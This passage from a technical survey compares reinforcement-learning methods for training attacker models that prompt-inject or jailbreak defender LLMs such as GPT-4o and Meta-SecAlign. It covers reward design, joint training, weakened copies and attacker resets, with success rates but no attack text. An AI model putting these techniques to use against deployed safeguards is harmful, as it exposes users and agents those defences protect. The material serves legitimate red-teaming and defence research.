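Training on an easy and a hard target together can also work on this benchmark. RL-Hammer, which does this, succeeded on 86% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano and on at least 94% against each of the other three models.

PISmith and AutoInject both attacked GPT-5-nano on the full AgentDojo benchmark, but their results don't show which remedy is better. PISmith's attacker succeeded on 38% of task pairs with ten attempts at each, while AutoInject's succeeded on 11.5% with up to 260 queries each. PISmith's attacker is larger, writes the whole injection and learns from many tasks, while AutoInject's writes only a short suffix and starts again on every pair. The two methods could also work together, with comparisons providing a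 signal until the first successes appear and the multiplier taking over after that.

### More entropy does not guarantee new strategies

Bullwinkel and colleagues had much less success with an adaptive entropy bonus based on PISmith's. They added it to AdvGRPO's 14-billion-parameter attacker and trained only that model, against GPT-4.1. They applied the bonus only to the first five tokens of each attack, which they thought determined its strategy, with an entropy cap of 2.0.

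The bonus was hard to tune. With a maximum coefficient of 0.15, entropy rose out of control and the attacks became incoherent. A coefficient of 0.1 avoided this, but the attacks became only slightly more varied and succeeded less often:

| Measure | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Final entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% |
| Shared wording between attacks | 0.42 | 0.30 |
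| Difference in meaning between attacks | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The attacks had less wording in common, but their meanings were hardly more varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues read samples and found that the attacks used the same few strategies with a wider range of settings and characters.

This doesn't contradict PISmith's results, because the two attackers had different problems. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, plain GRPO hardly began to learn, so a bonus that led to a few more successes had a large effect. AdvGRPO's attacker already succeeded 84% of the time without the bonus, so it had plenty of successes to learn from, but it lacked variety. AdvGRPO also used a maximum coefficient ten times PISmith's and a cap four times as high.

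The two results suggest that an entropy bonus can help an attacker find its first successes but doesn't reliably keep it exploring afterwards. He et al. found that PISmith's attacks reuse a few strategies, which is consistent with this.

Tava's follow-up study suggests why variety is hard to restore. Attacks that most resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled earlier failures, both when the defender was fixed and after it had been updated. A success-only reward therefore keeps steering the attacker toward attacks like those that worked before. PISmith's multiplier would probably strengthen this effect while successes are rare, which is another reason to pair it with something that encourages exploration.

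Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly instead of rewarding less predictable tokens. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a diversity reward made some attackers more varied and more successful on unfamiliar goals, but training became less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

### Resampling uninformative groups

Researchers who train models on mathematics have developed general methods for handling groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. *DAPO*, for example, replaces these groups by resampling until the batch is full. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for school mathematics, reports that resampling required generating three to nine times as many samples per batch.

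The cost is much higher when successes are rare. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that at first solved only about 2% of the problems in each batch. Filling one batch with informative groups took about 50 times as many attempts as the batch could hold. The table compares plain GRPO with two resampling runs:

| Method | Attempts generated | Updates | Average accuracy |
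|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 540,672 | 1,056 | 49.9% |
| Resampling, limited attempts | 827,392 | 32 | 35.1% |
| Resampling, same number of updates | 2,859,008 | 1,056 | 49.6% |

Resampling with about one and a half times as many attempts as plain GRPO completed only 32 updates and produced a much weaker model. Even with more than five times as many, it only matched plain GRPO.

These figures suggest that resampling would be a poor remedy for a stalled attacker. Yin and colleagues argue that it would discard almost the entire batch, but do not test it. Tava and AdvGRPO don't test it either, since they ignore uninformative groups during attacker training without replacing them.

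DAPO's second feature, Clip-Higher, is meant to prevent entropy collapse. GRPO's clipping rule typically stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 20% in one update, so an update does little to push a token's probability from 1% to above 1.2%. Clip-Higher raises this upper limit, which lets unlikely tokens become common faster. This could help an attacker learn from an unusual attack that worked, but it doesn't help when every attack fails, because there is no success to reinforce.

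### Learning from groups that all fail

Le and colleagues keep the uninformative groups instead. They call the problems that produce them zero-variance prompts, and their method, RL-ZVP, rewards every attempt in a group that all succeeded and penalises every attempt in a group that all failed. The size of the penalty varies from token to token. In a failed attempt, token t gets the advantage

A_t = −α × (H_max − H_t)

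where H_t is the model's entropy when it chose that token, H_max is the highest entropy anywhere in the attempt, and α is a constant that worked best at 0.1. If three tokens have entropies of 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0, their advantages are −0.19, −0.10 and 0. The model becomes less likely to repeat the choices it was surest of, and it keeps its options open at the points where it was undecided.

This could help a collapsed attacker by making it less likely to repeat wording to which it assigns too high a probability. But RL-ZVP treats failed attacks alike, however close they came to success, so it can discourage the old wording without indicating what to try instead. It would also penalise wording that should have a high probability, such as correct grammar or the markers that a format requires.

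In mathematics, RL-ZVP raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 49.9% to 55.1% with no extra attempts. For a stalled attacker, an experiment on a smaller model is more relevant, because it separates the effects of the two kinds of group:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 46.8% |
| Full RL-ZVP | 49.9% |
| Learning only from groups that all succeed | 47.8% |
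| Learning only from groups that all fail | 47.3% |
| Same reward or penalty for every token | 46.9% |

A stalled attacker has almost no groups in which every attempt succeeds, so it would have to rely on the version that learns from failed groups. That version gained only half a point over plain GRPO. The method is also sensitive to α, since the full version did no better than plain GRPO at 0.05 and slightly worse at 0.3.

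*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), by another team, reports smaller benefits from adding RL-ZVP to a different GRPO system. Two small Qwen models' scores on language tasks rose from 28.7 to 29.0 and from 47.4 to 47.5. Le and colleagues tested their method only on tasks with checkable answers and success-only rewards. An attacker's reward can have the same form, but they did not train attackers.

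*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) changes how the model generates attempts instead of how it learns from them. For problems that keep producing uniform groups, it adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. This improved results on mathematics benchmarks, but the evidence so far is limited to mathematics. An attacker could use a higher temperature on goals where it always fails, which would add variety without a bonus that competes with the reward for success. Like an entropy bonus, however, a higher temperature varies the wording without favouring attacks that are closer to working.

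Two other methods resemble PISmith's multiplier. *EFRame* (2025) generates extra attempts at hard problems and trains only on the correct ones, discarding more than 95% of them as a result. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues) replaces the group average with a quantile, a value that a chosen share of the rewards do not exceed. On a hard problem this value is zero, so only the rare successes affect training. Both methods were developed for reasoning models and still need at least one success.

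If the model never succeeds, the developer can supply a success from elsewhere. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) does this for a student model that learns from a stronger teacher. When all the student's attempts at a problem fail, the student also trains on a correct solution from the teacher, which has the same effect as giving every token of that solution an advantage of 1. To use this on a stalled attacker, the developer would need attacks that already work against the current defender. Human testers or a stronger attacker might provide some, but the developer would then already know about those weaknesses, so the method would be worth using only if the attacker learned from these examples to find other weaknesses.

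## Difficulty curricula built from weaker defenders and a head start for the attacker

An attacker that fails every time against a robust defender may still succeed against a weaker one. Some attacks that beat the weaker model also beat the robust one, so the attacker can train on reward earned against the weaker model early on, when it earns none against the robust one. The weaker model might be an unrelated model, a copy of the target that the developer has deliberately weakened, or an older checkpoint. Developers can also give the attacker a head start by training it before co-training begins.

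### Training on an easy and a robust model together

Wen and colleagues noticed such transfer while training RL-Hammer's attacker against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no special defence against injection. Midway through training, the attacker occasionally found attacks that also worked on a robust model. With more training it overfitted to the easy model, and few of its attacks carried over. The team therefore tested every attack on both models from the start and combined the two results into one reward:

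- 1 if the attack beats both models
- α if it beats only the robust model
- 1 − α if it beats only the easy model
- 0 if it beats neither

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. When α is 0.5, the reward is the share of models that the attack beats. The same idea extends to three or more models.

Suppose the attacker makes eight attempts at a goal. Three beat only the easy model and five beat neither. Training on the robust model alone would give eight zero rewards and no update. With the joint reward, the three partial successes have an advantage of 1.29 and the five failures have −0.77. GRPO's normalisation cancels α, so the attacker gets the same update as it would from training on the easy model alone.

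The weight matters once an attack beats both models. If one of the three partial successes also beats the robust model, the group looks like this:

| Models beaten | Attacks | Reward at α = 0.5 | Advantage | Reward at α = 0.9 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.12 | 1 | 2.62 |
| Easy only | 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.46 |

At 0.5, the update still favours attacks that beat only the easy model, though less than the attack that beats both models. At 0.9, it slightly discourages them.

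Joint training on the easy and robust models works better than training on them in sequence, probably because it gives a higher reward to methods that beat both models while the attacker is still exploring. There are usually several ways to beat the easy model, and an attacker that trains on it alone has no reason to prefer one that also beats the robust model. It may have abandoned that method by the time it faces the robust model.

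The easy model stops providing a useful training signal once the attacker beats it consistently. If all eight attacks beat the easy model and none beats the robust one, they all earn 1 − α and every advantage is zero. The attacker has to find a weakness that both models share before it reaches that point. The easy model doesn't help the attacker find a weakness that only the robust model has, because it gives no reward for getting closer to one.

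### How much joint training helped RL-Hammer

Wen and colleagues tested their attackers on 100 InjecAgent cases that they had kept out of training. The untrained attacker never succeeded against GPT-4o, and neither did an attacker trained only on the easy Llama model. After joint training on Llama and GPT-4o, the attacker succeeded 98% of the time. Results against other targets were similar:

| Target | Untrained attacker | Trained on the easy model alone | Joint training |
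|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0% | 43% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 0% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 13% | 77% |

Meta-SecAlign-8B is the exception in the middle column. Meta built it by training the same Llama model to resist injections, so the two models probably share many weaknesses. An attacker that starts with a 43% success rate can learn from plenty of informative groups, so training on the easy model first might have been enough for this target. Wen and colleagues found that rewards against GPT-4o stayed near zero even when the attacker continued training on it directly.

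GPT-5-mini served as an intermediate target in training an attacker against GPT-5. An attacker trained on Llama and GPT-5-mini never succeeded against GPT-5, while one trained on all three models succeeded 72% of the time. However, the attacker trained on all three succeeded against GPT-5-mini 29% of the time, compared with 92% for the one that hadn't trained on GPT-5. Adding a harder target can therefore make the attacker less effective against an easier one.

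The ablations support both parts of the method, although Wen and colleagues present them as training curves from single comparisons. Joint training started as slowly as training on the robust model alone, but reward on the robust model rose after reward on the easy one. Compared with the graded joint reward, a "hard" version, which presumably gives reward only when an attack succeeds on both models, led to much slower learning and substantially weaker attacks. This fits the worked example, since a hard reward gives eight zeros to a group whose attacks succeed only on the easy model.

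### Weakening a copy of the target

An unrelated model that is easy to attack may not share the target's weaknesses. In AUTO-RT, Liu and colleagues instead fine-tune a copy of the target on harmful answers, which weakens its safety training. They then test each attack on both the copy and the original. The attack's reward is 0 if the copy responds safely, 1 if only the copy gives a harmful response, and 2 if both do.

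An attack that succeeds against the original defender but not the copy gets no reward. Liu and colleagues accept this because it rarely happened in their experiments. RL-Hammer would give such an attack a reward of α.

Both rewards can draw the attacker towards attacks that don't work on the original model. Suppose one strategy always beats the weakened copy and never the original, while another beats both models 40% of the time and otherwise fails on both. AUTO-RT's reward averages 1 for the first strategy and 0.8 for the second, so the attacker gets a higher reward for the strategy that never works on the original. RL-Hammer's reward at α = 0.5 ranks them the same way, at 0.5 and 0.4. Liu and colleagues recognise that AUTO-RT's reward lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, so the choice of weakened copy matters a great deal.

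A copy of the defender that is too similar to the original blocks the same attacks, so it gives the attacker no extra signal. But if the copy is so weak that it gives harmful answers to almost anything, beating it reveals little about the original. To find a level in between, Liu and colleagues fine-tune a series of copies, each on more harmful data than the last, and try the same attacks on all of them.

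An attack that works on one copy should normally work on the weaker copies too. Suppose an attack fails on the original and the first copy, works on the second, and fails on the third and fourth. The second copy breaks this order, and Liu and colleagues call it the first inverse for that attack. A copy's First Inverse Rate is the share of attacks for which it is the first inverse. Liu and colleagues choose the last copy before this rate rises sharply, because they think a sharp rise means the fine-tuning has begun to disrupt the model's behaviour in general.

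They checked this rule on six targets, with six copies of each. The copy the rule selected produced the best attacker, and weaker copies were easier to break but brought no further improvement. The developer still has to judge what counts as a sharp rise.

### What the weakened copy adds

Against Llama 2 7B Chat, plain reinforcement learning produced strategies that succeeded 0.5% of the time, and AUTO-RT raised this to 13.5%. That gain comes from the whole method, which has a second component. AUTO-RT ends an attempt early, with a penalty, if the strategy repeats earlier ones or the attack drifts from the original request. Liu and colleagues tested the two components separately on ten targets, including these six:

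| Target | Plain reinforcement learning | Early stopping only | Weakened copy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 2.1% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.2% | 7.4% | 25.3% | 48.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 17.8% | 22.9% | 35.2% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 15.0% | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 15.7% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| R2D2 | 8.6% | 9.1% | 9.8% | 12.5% |

On average across the ten targets, the weakened copy alone added about 8 points, early stopping alone added about 3, and the two together added 18. The copy helped a lot on some models and hardly at all on others. A low starting rate doesn't fully explain the difference, because Vicuna 13B started higher than Llama 3 8B and still gained much more.

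R2D2 is the most relevant target for co-training because its developers trained it against automated attacks. The weakened copy added only 1.2 points against R2D2. Even the full method did worse than prompting a model with four example attacks, which succeeded 27.2% of the time. One adversarially trained model isn't enough to draw a conclusion, but this result provides no evidence that a weakened copy helps most where an attacker is most likely to stall.

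Liu and colleagues also defended each target against the first set of strategies and then attacked it again. Across the ten targets, the second attack succeeded about 14% of the time with plain reinforcement learning and 36% with AUTO-RT. They attribute much of this gain to the weakened copy, but early stopping alone also reached 36%. With either the weakened copy or early stopping alone, the second attack did better on average than the first, so the added defences may not have been very effective. The test is therefore weak evidence about attacking a defender that has become more robust.

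A developer who can't fine-tune the target can weaken it by putting examples in its prompt. This version of AUTO-RT succeeded 14.9% of the time against Llama 3 70B and 14.5% against Qwen 2.5 72B, compared with about 5% for plain reinforcement learning.

All of these targets date from 2024 or earlier, and several had little safety training. The reported rates are also optimistic for every method, because they average the 100 strategies that did best on the same test requests. The comparisons between methods are therefore more useful than the absolute figures.

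### Where joint training falls short

Yin and colleagues argue that training on several targets takes more resources and doesn't solve the underlying problem. In their tests against Meta-SecAlign-8B, RL-Hammer averaged 48% over 13 benchmarks, while PISmith averaged 87%. On InjecAgent, though, the two were nearly equal, at 98% and 99%.

Grouping the 13 benchmarks by type of task helps explain the difference:

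| Type of task | Plain GRPO | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (4 benchmarks) | 7% | 75% | 93% |
| Questions with retrieved documents (3) | 6% | 50% | 92% |
| Long documents and code (6) | 4% | 30% | 80% |

All three attackers trained only on 100 examples from one question-answering benchmark. On that benchmark, RL-Hammer succeeded 78% of the time and PISmith 94%. The gap was wider on tasks that differed more from the training examples. For the InjecAgent test, both methods trained on cases from InjecAgent itself. Joint training therefore seems to get the attacker started reliably, but its attacks carry over less well to new tasks.

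Yin and colleagues suggest that the undefended and defended models may give mismatched signals, but this can't be the whole explanation, since RL-Hammer used the same pair of models on InjecAgent and did almost as well as PISmith. More likely, the attacker settles on one method that beats both models on the training tasks. Wen and colleagues report that RL-Hammer tends to converge on a single pattern, although separate runs can find different ones. PISmith's entropy bonus may delay this long enough for the attacker to find a method that works more widely. Joint training and an entropy bonus could be combined, but the PISmith comparison doesn't test this.

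Joint training can also work on a hard benchmark. On AgentDojo, where an agent must choose among many tools, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 21% for the best template. GPT-4o carried out the same instructions only 63% of the time when they came directly from the user, so the attacker was fairly close to the practical limit.

Chen and colleagues, who developed AutoInject, object that RL-Hammer has to run a weaker model in the target's environment. They consider this a strong assumption because a real attacker rarely has access to the system it is attacking. They report that AutoInject's attacks are competitive with RL-Hammer's despite less access, less training data and fewer queries.

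The objection matters for judging what an outsider could do, but much less for a developer who trains an attacker against its own model. The developer controls the environment and already has weaker versions of the defender, including the model before safety training and every checkpoint saved during co-training.

### Old checkpoints as easy targets

Choosing among those versions is not simple. A checkpoint from early in co-training differs from the current defender mainly in being vulnerable to attacks that the defender has since learned to block. An attacker rewarded for beating the old checkpoint may go back to those attacks. If every attack in a group uses a method that always beats the old checkpoint and never beats the current one, they all earn the same reward, 1 − α, and the attacker learns nothing from them.

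Joint training still depends on exploration, because the old checkpoint is more useful if the attacker also tries methods that the defender hasn't trained against. Some of these may work only on the old checkpoint at first, and improving them there could produce an attack that also works on the current defender.

RL-Hammer's success against Meta-SecAlign-8B is encouraging, because that defender is a hardened version of the easy model. But Meta hardened it before RL-Hammer's attacker existed, whereas a co-trained defender has learned to block its own attacker's methods. A model from before safety training, or a copy weakened as Liu and colleagues describe, may be a better easy target because its weaknesses are broader. The developer can check this with only a few hundred varied attacks on each candidate and on the current defender. A useful candidate would fall to some but not all of the attacks,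 and would be especially vulnerable to the few that beat the current defender.

The comparison needs at least a few attacks that beat the current defender. Without them, the developer can tell which models are easy to attack but not which ones share the defender's remaining weaknesses.

### AdvGRPO's staged training

Giving the attacker a head start addresses an earlier problem, in which the defender pulls ahead before the attacker has learned anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues train AdvGRPO's attacker in stages against a fixed GPT-4.1 before training it against the defender they want to improve.

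In the first stage, which uses single messages, the attacker learns to stop refusing the task and to write attacks that work in one attempt. On held-out AdvBench requests, this stage raised the success rate of the 7-billion-parameter attacker from 16% to 73% and that of the 14-billion-parameter attacker from 23% to 79%.

The next stage trains the resulting model on conversations, which end early if the judge scores a reply above 0.9. After this stage, the smaller attacker matched the larger one's 90% on AdvBench, although the tests allowed up to five turns and training allowed only three.

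The published co-training results start from the single-message attacker, so they don't reflect the conversation stage. At first the attacker earned high rewards and the defender struggled. The defender then became safer, and both models' rewards levelled off after about 500 steps. Starting with a capable attacker makes the defender's safety rewards vary from the beginning, which gives both models something to learn from.

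To measure the effect of the head start, Bullwinkel and colleagues co-trained three defenders with it and three without it, for 300 steps each. The table gives attack success rates against the defenders, with standard deviations over the three runs:

| Test set | Before co-training | With head start | Without head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 7.1% ± 1.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.9% ± 0.6 | 3.1% ± 2.2 |
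| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 32.1% ± 16.9 |
| DAN | 39.3% | 22.9% ± 5.8 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |

The defenders trained with the head start did better on all four test sets. The improvement didn't come from refusing more harmless requests, since the two versions answered 95.6% and 96.9% of those in XSTest. The evidence is modest, though, because the largest gap, 10.3 points on WildJailbreak, is much smaller than the variation in results without the head start. All four test sets also measure the same few defenders, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate experiments.

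Even without the head start, co-training produced most of the improvement. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 86% to 32%, so the attacker must have found many useful weaknesses despite starting untrained. The head-start version also had more attacker training, because its attacker had trained before the 300 steps began. A fairer comparison would give the untrained attacker the same number of extra steps, perhaps against the initial defender.

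### MAGIC's supervised first phase

MAGIC gives its attacker a head start by training it on examples. The attacker first trains on 8,800 attacks from SorryBench, a public benchmark that rewrites 440 harmful requests in 20 ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied reasoning that connects each original request to its rewritten version. The attacker also learns from 20,000 harmless requests that another model rewrote to look suspicious.

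This method can work even when the attacker would never succeed by itself, because the examples come from elsewhere. It also influences which attacks the attacker tries later. During reinforcement learning, an attacker trained without the supervised phase increasingly relied on a few strategies, while the attacker trained with it moved to a broader mixture, including some strategies that were rare or absent in the examples. Wen and colleagues nevertheless describe exploration as highly sensitive to this initial training.

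Their ablation appears to contradict AdvGRPO's. They compared attackers with and without the supervised phase, and also tried freezing the attacker after that phase so that only the defender kept learning:

| Defender | Version | Harmful WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Before training | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
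| | No head start | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| | Head start, then frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| | Head start and co-training | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before training | 65.9% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| | No head start | 4.1% | 84.0% | 87.6% |
| | Head start, then frozen attacker | 2.8% | 68.0% | 74.4% |
| | Head start and co-training | 28.1% | 95.6% | 96.4% |

Without the head start, both defenders blocked more harmful attacks, but they also refused more harmless requests. Judging the defenders only by attack success would make the weaker attacker seem better for training.

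The difference from AdvGRPO probably comes from how the two systems use harmless requests. MAGIC's attacker disguises harmless requests, so a more skilled attacker makes it harder for the defender to recognise which requests it should answer, and the defender learns from that practice. AdvGRPO gives its defender ordinary harmless requests, so a stronger attacker makes only the harmful ones more difficult. Giving the attacker a head start in MAGIC therefore makes the defender more helpful, but attacks succeed more often. In AdvGRPO, it seems to improve safety with little effect on helpfulness. The MAGIC results don't include variation over repeated runs, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

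In the Llama comparison, the attacker without a head start was a model whose tendency to refuse had already been removed, so the difference can't come only from an attacker refusing to take part. Training on examples must also have changed how well the attacker rewrote requests.

Neither ablation shows whether a head start prevents a stall once the defender becomes robust. The late decline that Yu and colleagues measured in MAGIC's attacker suggests it doesn't.

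A separate comparison shows that examples don't guarantee a strong attacker even at the start. Jailbreak-R1, an earlier system, begins with curated examples and then trains in several stages. Wen and colleagues, who developed RL-Hammer, found that single attempts by Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 9.6% of AdvBench requests against GPT-4o. RL-Hammer succeeded on 99.0% without example attacks. The systems differ in many ways, so the gap doesn't show that the examples did harm.

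### Why one warm-up helped and another did not

RL-Hammer's attacker gained nothing against GPT-4o from training first on an easier model, but AdvGRPO's attacker benefited from training first on GPT-4.1. The main difference is that RL-Hammer's attacker moved from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to the much more robust GPT-4o, while AdvGRPO's moved to an easier target, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not yet had any adversarial training.

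Attacks developed against a strong model are more likely to work on a weak one than the other way round. An RL-Hammer attacker trained jointly against GPT-4o and the easier Llama model also beat Llama 98% of the time, but one trained against Llama alone never succeeded against GPT-4o. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as their target because attacks trained against a relatively strong model transferred better. Their 14-billion-parameter attacker, trained on single messages, succeeded on 69% to 78% of AdvBench requests against three smaller models it had not trained against.

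Defenders can't be ranked on a single scale of strength, however. RL-Hammer's GPT-4o attacker succeeded 70% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign but only 14% against the 8-billion-parameter version. The attacker trained on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 2% of the time against GPT-4o. A warm-up target should therefore have a similar kind of protection to the final defender and be at least as hard to attack.

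The defender also has to be beatable. GPT-4.1 was hard enough to teach useful attacks, but AdvGRPO's untrained 14-billion-parameter attacker already succeeded on 23% of requests against it. If every request had that success rate, 88% of groups of eight would be informative even with a success-only reward, and AdvGRPO also used partial credit.

This limits what a developer can copy from AdvGRPO. A company hardening its strongest model may have no stronger model to use for a warm-up. Training first on a weaker one could leave the attacker, like RL-Hammer's, with methods that fail on the real target. In that case it makes more sense to train the attacker against the weaker model and the current defender together, so that attacks that transfer to the defender earn extra reward before the attacker has specialised.

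### How much to train each side

Developers can also keep the attacker ahead during co-training by letting it learn more than the defender in each round. MAGIC and AdvGRPO don't do this. MAGIC trains the defender first and switches between the two models every 15 steps, giving each the same number of updates. AdvGRPO switches every 10 steps.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a faster schedule, in which the models switched after every step. Attack success against the defender rose from 21.8% to 22.9% on WildJailbreak, from 4.9% to 6.0% on HarmBench and from 22.9% to 28.2% on DAN. These increases are small compared with the variation between runs. Both models still got equal shares of the training, so the test measured the effect of how often they switch, not how much each one trains.

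Tava's first study gave the attacker up to ten times as many optimizer steps as the defender, and the attacker never ran out of informative groups. This fits the idea that finding attacks takes more training than blocking them, but the study had no comparison run in which both got the same number of steps.

Extra attacker steps are most useful before the attacker's training stalls. If only one in 1,000 attacks succeeds, ten extra steps with RL-Hammer's batch size would produce less than one informative group on average, so the attacker would hardly change. At that point, the developer needs an easier target, a better reward or new examples.

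Unlike a fixed ratio, a more flexible schedule would pause the defender's training when the attacker's success rate fell below some level and resume it when the rate recovered. Tava's rule, which requires a minimum number of successful attacks for a defender update, is a simple version of this. If the attacker has stalled completely, though, pausing the defender only stops the gap from growing.

### Choosing easier goals

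Researchers who train models on mathematics often adjust difficulty by choosing problems that the model solves some of the time. An attacker could similarly spend more attempts on goals that it achieves some of the time. Suppose it succeeds on 10% of attempts at each of ten goals and never succeeds at another 90. If it chooses goals at random, 5.7% of groups of eight attempts will be informative, compared with 57% if it trains only on the ten easier goals.

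RL-Hammer, AdvGRPO and MAGIC don't use success rates to select goals. RL-Hammer goes through its whole training set 40 times, AdvGRPO picks goals at random, and MAGIC samples from a fixed collection. AutoInject comes a little closer because it stops working on a goal after a full success, but it doesn't use success rates to choose the next goal.

Yin and colleagues argue that methods based on difficulty don't suit prompt injection, because a strong defence makes nearly every goal too hard. The objection is good when the attacker fails at every goal, but weaker when some goals are easier than others.

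Their own results show that goals can differ enough to matter. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an attacker trained with plain GRPO succeeded on 10% of single attempts at the question-answering benchmark used for training and on none at HotpotQA-Long. PISmith's attacker also trained only on the easier benchmark, yet it succeeded 61% of the time on HotpotQA-Long.

Transfer between goals seems especially likely for prompt injection. RL-Hammer's attacks often wrap the same text around whatever instruction the attacker wants the agent to follow, so a method learned on one goal can work on many others. For jailbreaks, a goal may be easy because the defender treats it as less dangerous, and a method that works on it may fail on more serious requests. A developer who selects easier goals would therefore need to keep testing the attacker on the hardest ones, even when the attacker learns nothing from those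 tests.

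## Restarting the attacker, or keeping it and widening the pool of defenders

Easier targets and goals give a stalled attacker new reward, but it may keep writing the kinds of attack that the defender has learned to block. Developers can reset the attacker's weights to an earlier state and train it again. Or they can keep the attacker and train it against many defenders, so it is less likely to settle on one method.

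### What a reset discards and restores

A reset usually returns the attacker to its state before reinforcement learning. Its writing becomes varied again, because in that state it has not yet learned to favour any attack. But it also loses any general skills it had gained, such as keeping to the goal.

Yu and colleagues' cross-tests help show when this trade is worth making. Against MAGIC's own defender, the trained attacker ended up succeeding 3.8% of the time, compared with 10.5% for an untrained model. If every request had the same success rate, 27% of groups of eight would be informative with the trained attacker and 59% with the untrained one, so a reset would have immediately more than doubled the number of informative groups.

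DACE's attacker also succeeded less often than the untrained model against its own defender, but about twice as often against unfamiliar defenders. Resetting the attacker would have given it a better start against its own defender but made it weaker against others.

A fresh attacker starts from the same weights as the old one did, so it will probably find the same easy attacks first. A reset therefore helps only if the defender can still block those attacks.

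### How Active Attacks works

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, built their training loop around regular resets. The attacker is a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the defenders are four small chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion. The judge is Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, and the reward is the probability it gives to the defender's response being harmful. Training lasts 5,000 steps, divided into rounds of 1,000:

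1. The attacker writes prompts, the defender answers them and the judge scores the answers. The program saves each prompt and score in a replay buffer, from which the attacker learns, and copies the successful prompts to a global dataset.
2. At the end of the round, the defender writes a refusal for every prompt in the global dataset. The program fine-tunes the defender on these refusals.
3. The program returns the attacker to its reference weights and clears the replay buffer.
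4. The fresh attacker begins the next round against the updated defender.

Clearing the buffer matters because its scores were measured against the old defender. An attacker that learned from them would go back to attacks that no longer work.

The researchers keep the global dataset through every reset. After the last round, they train an attacker to imitate all the prompts in it, draw 1,024 prompts from that attacker, and fine-tune the final defender on them. The defender therefore learns from all the rounds together, and the order in which the attacks were found matters less.

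The attacker learns with a method based on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, instead of GRPO. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the attacks with the highest reward. A GFlowNet tries to produce every attack x in proportion to a target weight:

p_ref(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Here p_ref(x) is the attack's probability under the reference model, r(x) is its average reward, and β is 0.1. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two kinds of attack, one with a reward of 0.9 and one with a reward of 0.5. The attacker then writes the first kind e^4, or about 55, times as often as the second, so the second makes up less than 2% of its output. Even a method designed for variety can therefore concentrate on the easiest attacks.

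If fine-tuning the defender cuts the first reward to 0.1, the proportions reverse, and the second kind should make up 98% of the output. The loop creates a curriculum because, as the defender learns to block the easy attacks, the harder ones become the best remaining source of reward.

If every attack scored zero, the exponential would always be 1 and the target would be the reference model. A completely stalled attacker would therefore drift back towards its starting behaviour even without a reset, but a reset takes it there immediately.

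### Results and the "400-fold" gain

Yun and colleagues measure the defence rate, the share of attacks that don't draw a harmful response. The rate averaged 91.0% across the four defenders and six sets of attacks after training on attacks from a plain GFlowNet, and 99.7% after training on those from Active Attacks. Two of the six sets came from attackers that don't use reinforcement learning, and even the original models blocked about 98% of those attacks. On the other four sets, the average was 87% with the plain GFlowNet and more than 99% with Active Attacks.

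The paper's headline result is a rise in cross-attack success from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400-fold. The lower figure is for GFlowNet prompts against a defender trained on Active Attacks prompts, and the higher figure is for Active Attacks prompts against a defender trained on GFlowNet prompts. The ratio therefore reflects the strength of both the attacks and the defences.

The gain for the Qwen defender also depends on very few successes. If each of the three runs tested 1,024 prompts, 0.07% is two successes out of 3,072. One more success would have cut the gain to about 320-fold, and one fewer would have raised it to about 960-fold. The gain is about 40-fold for Gemma and 120-fold for Mistral, and it can't be calculated for Llama because the GFlowNet prompts never succeeded.

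Testing both sets of prompts on the same defenders gives a fairer picture. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four models:

| Attacks used to train the defender | GFlowNet prompts | Active Attacks prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| REINFORCE | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNet | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.2% | 0.4% |

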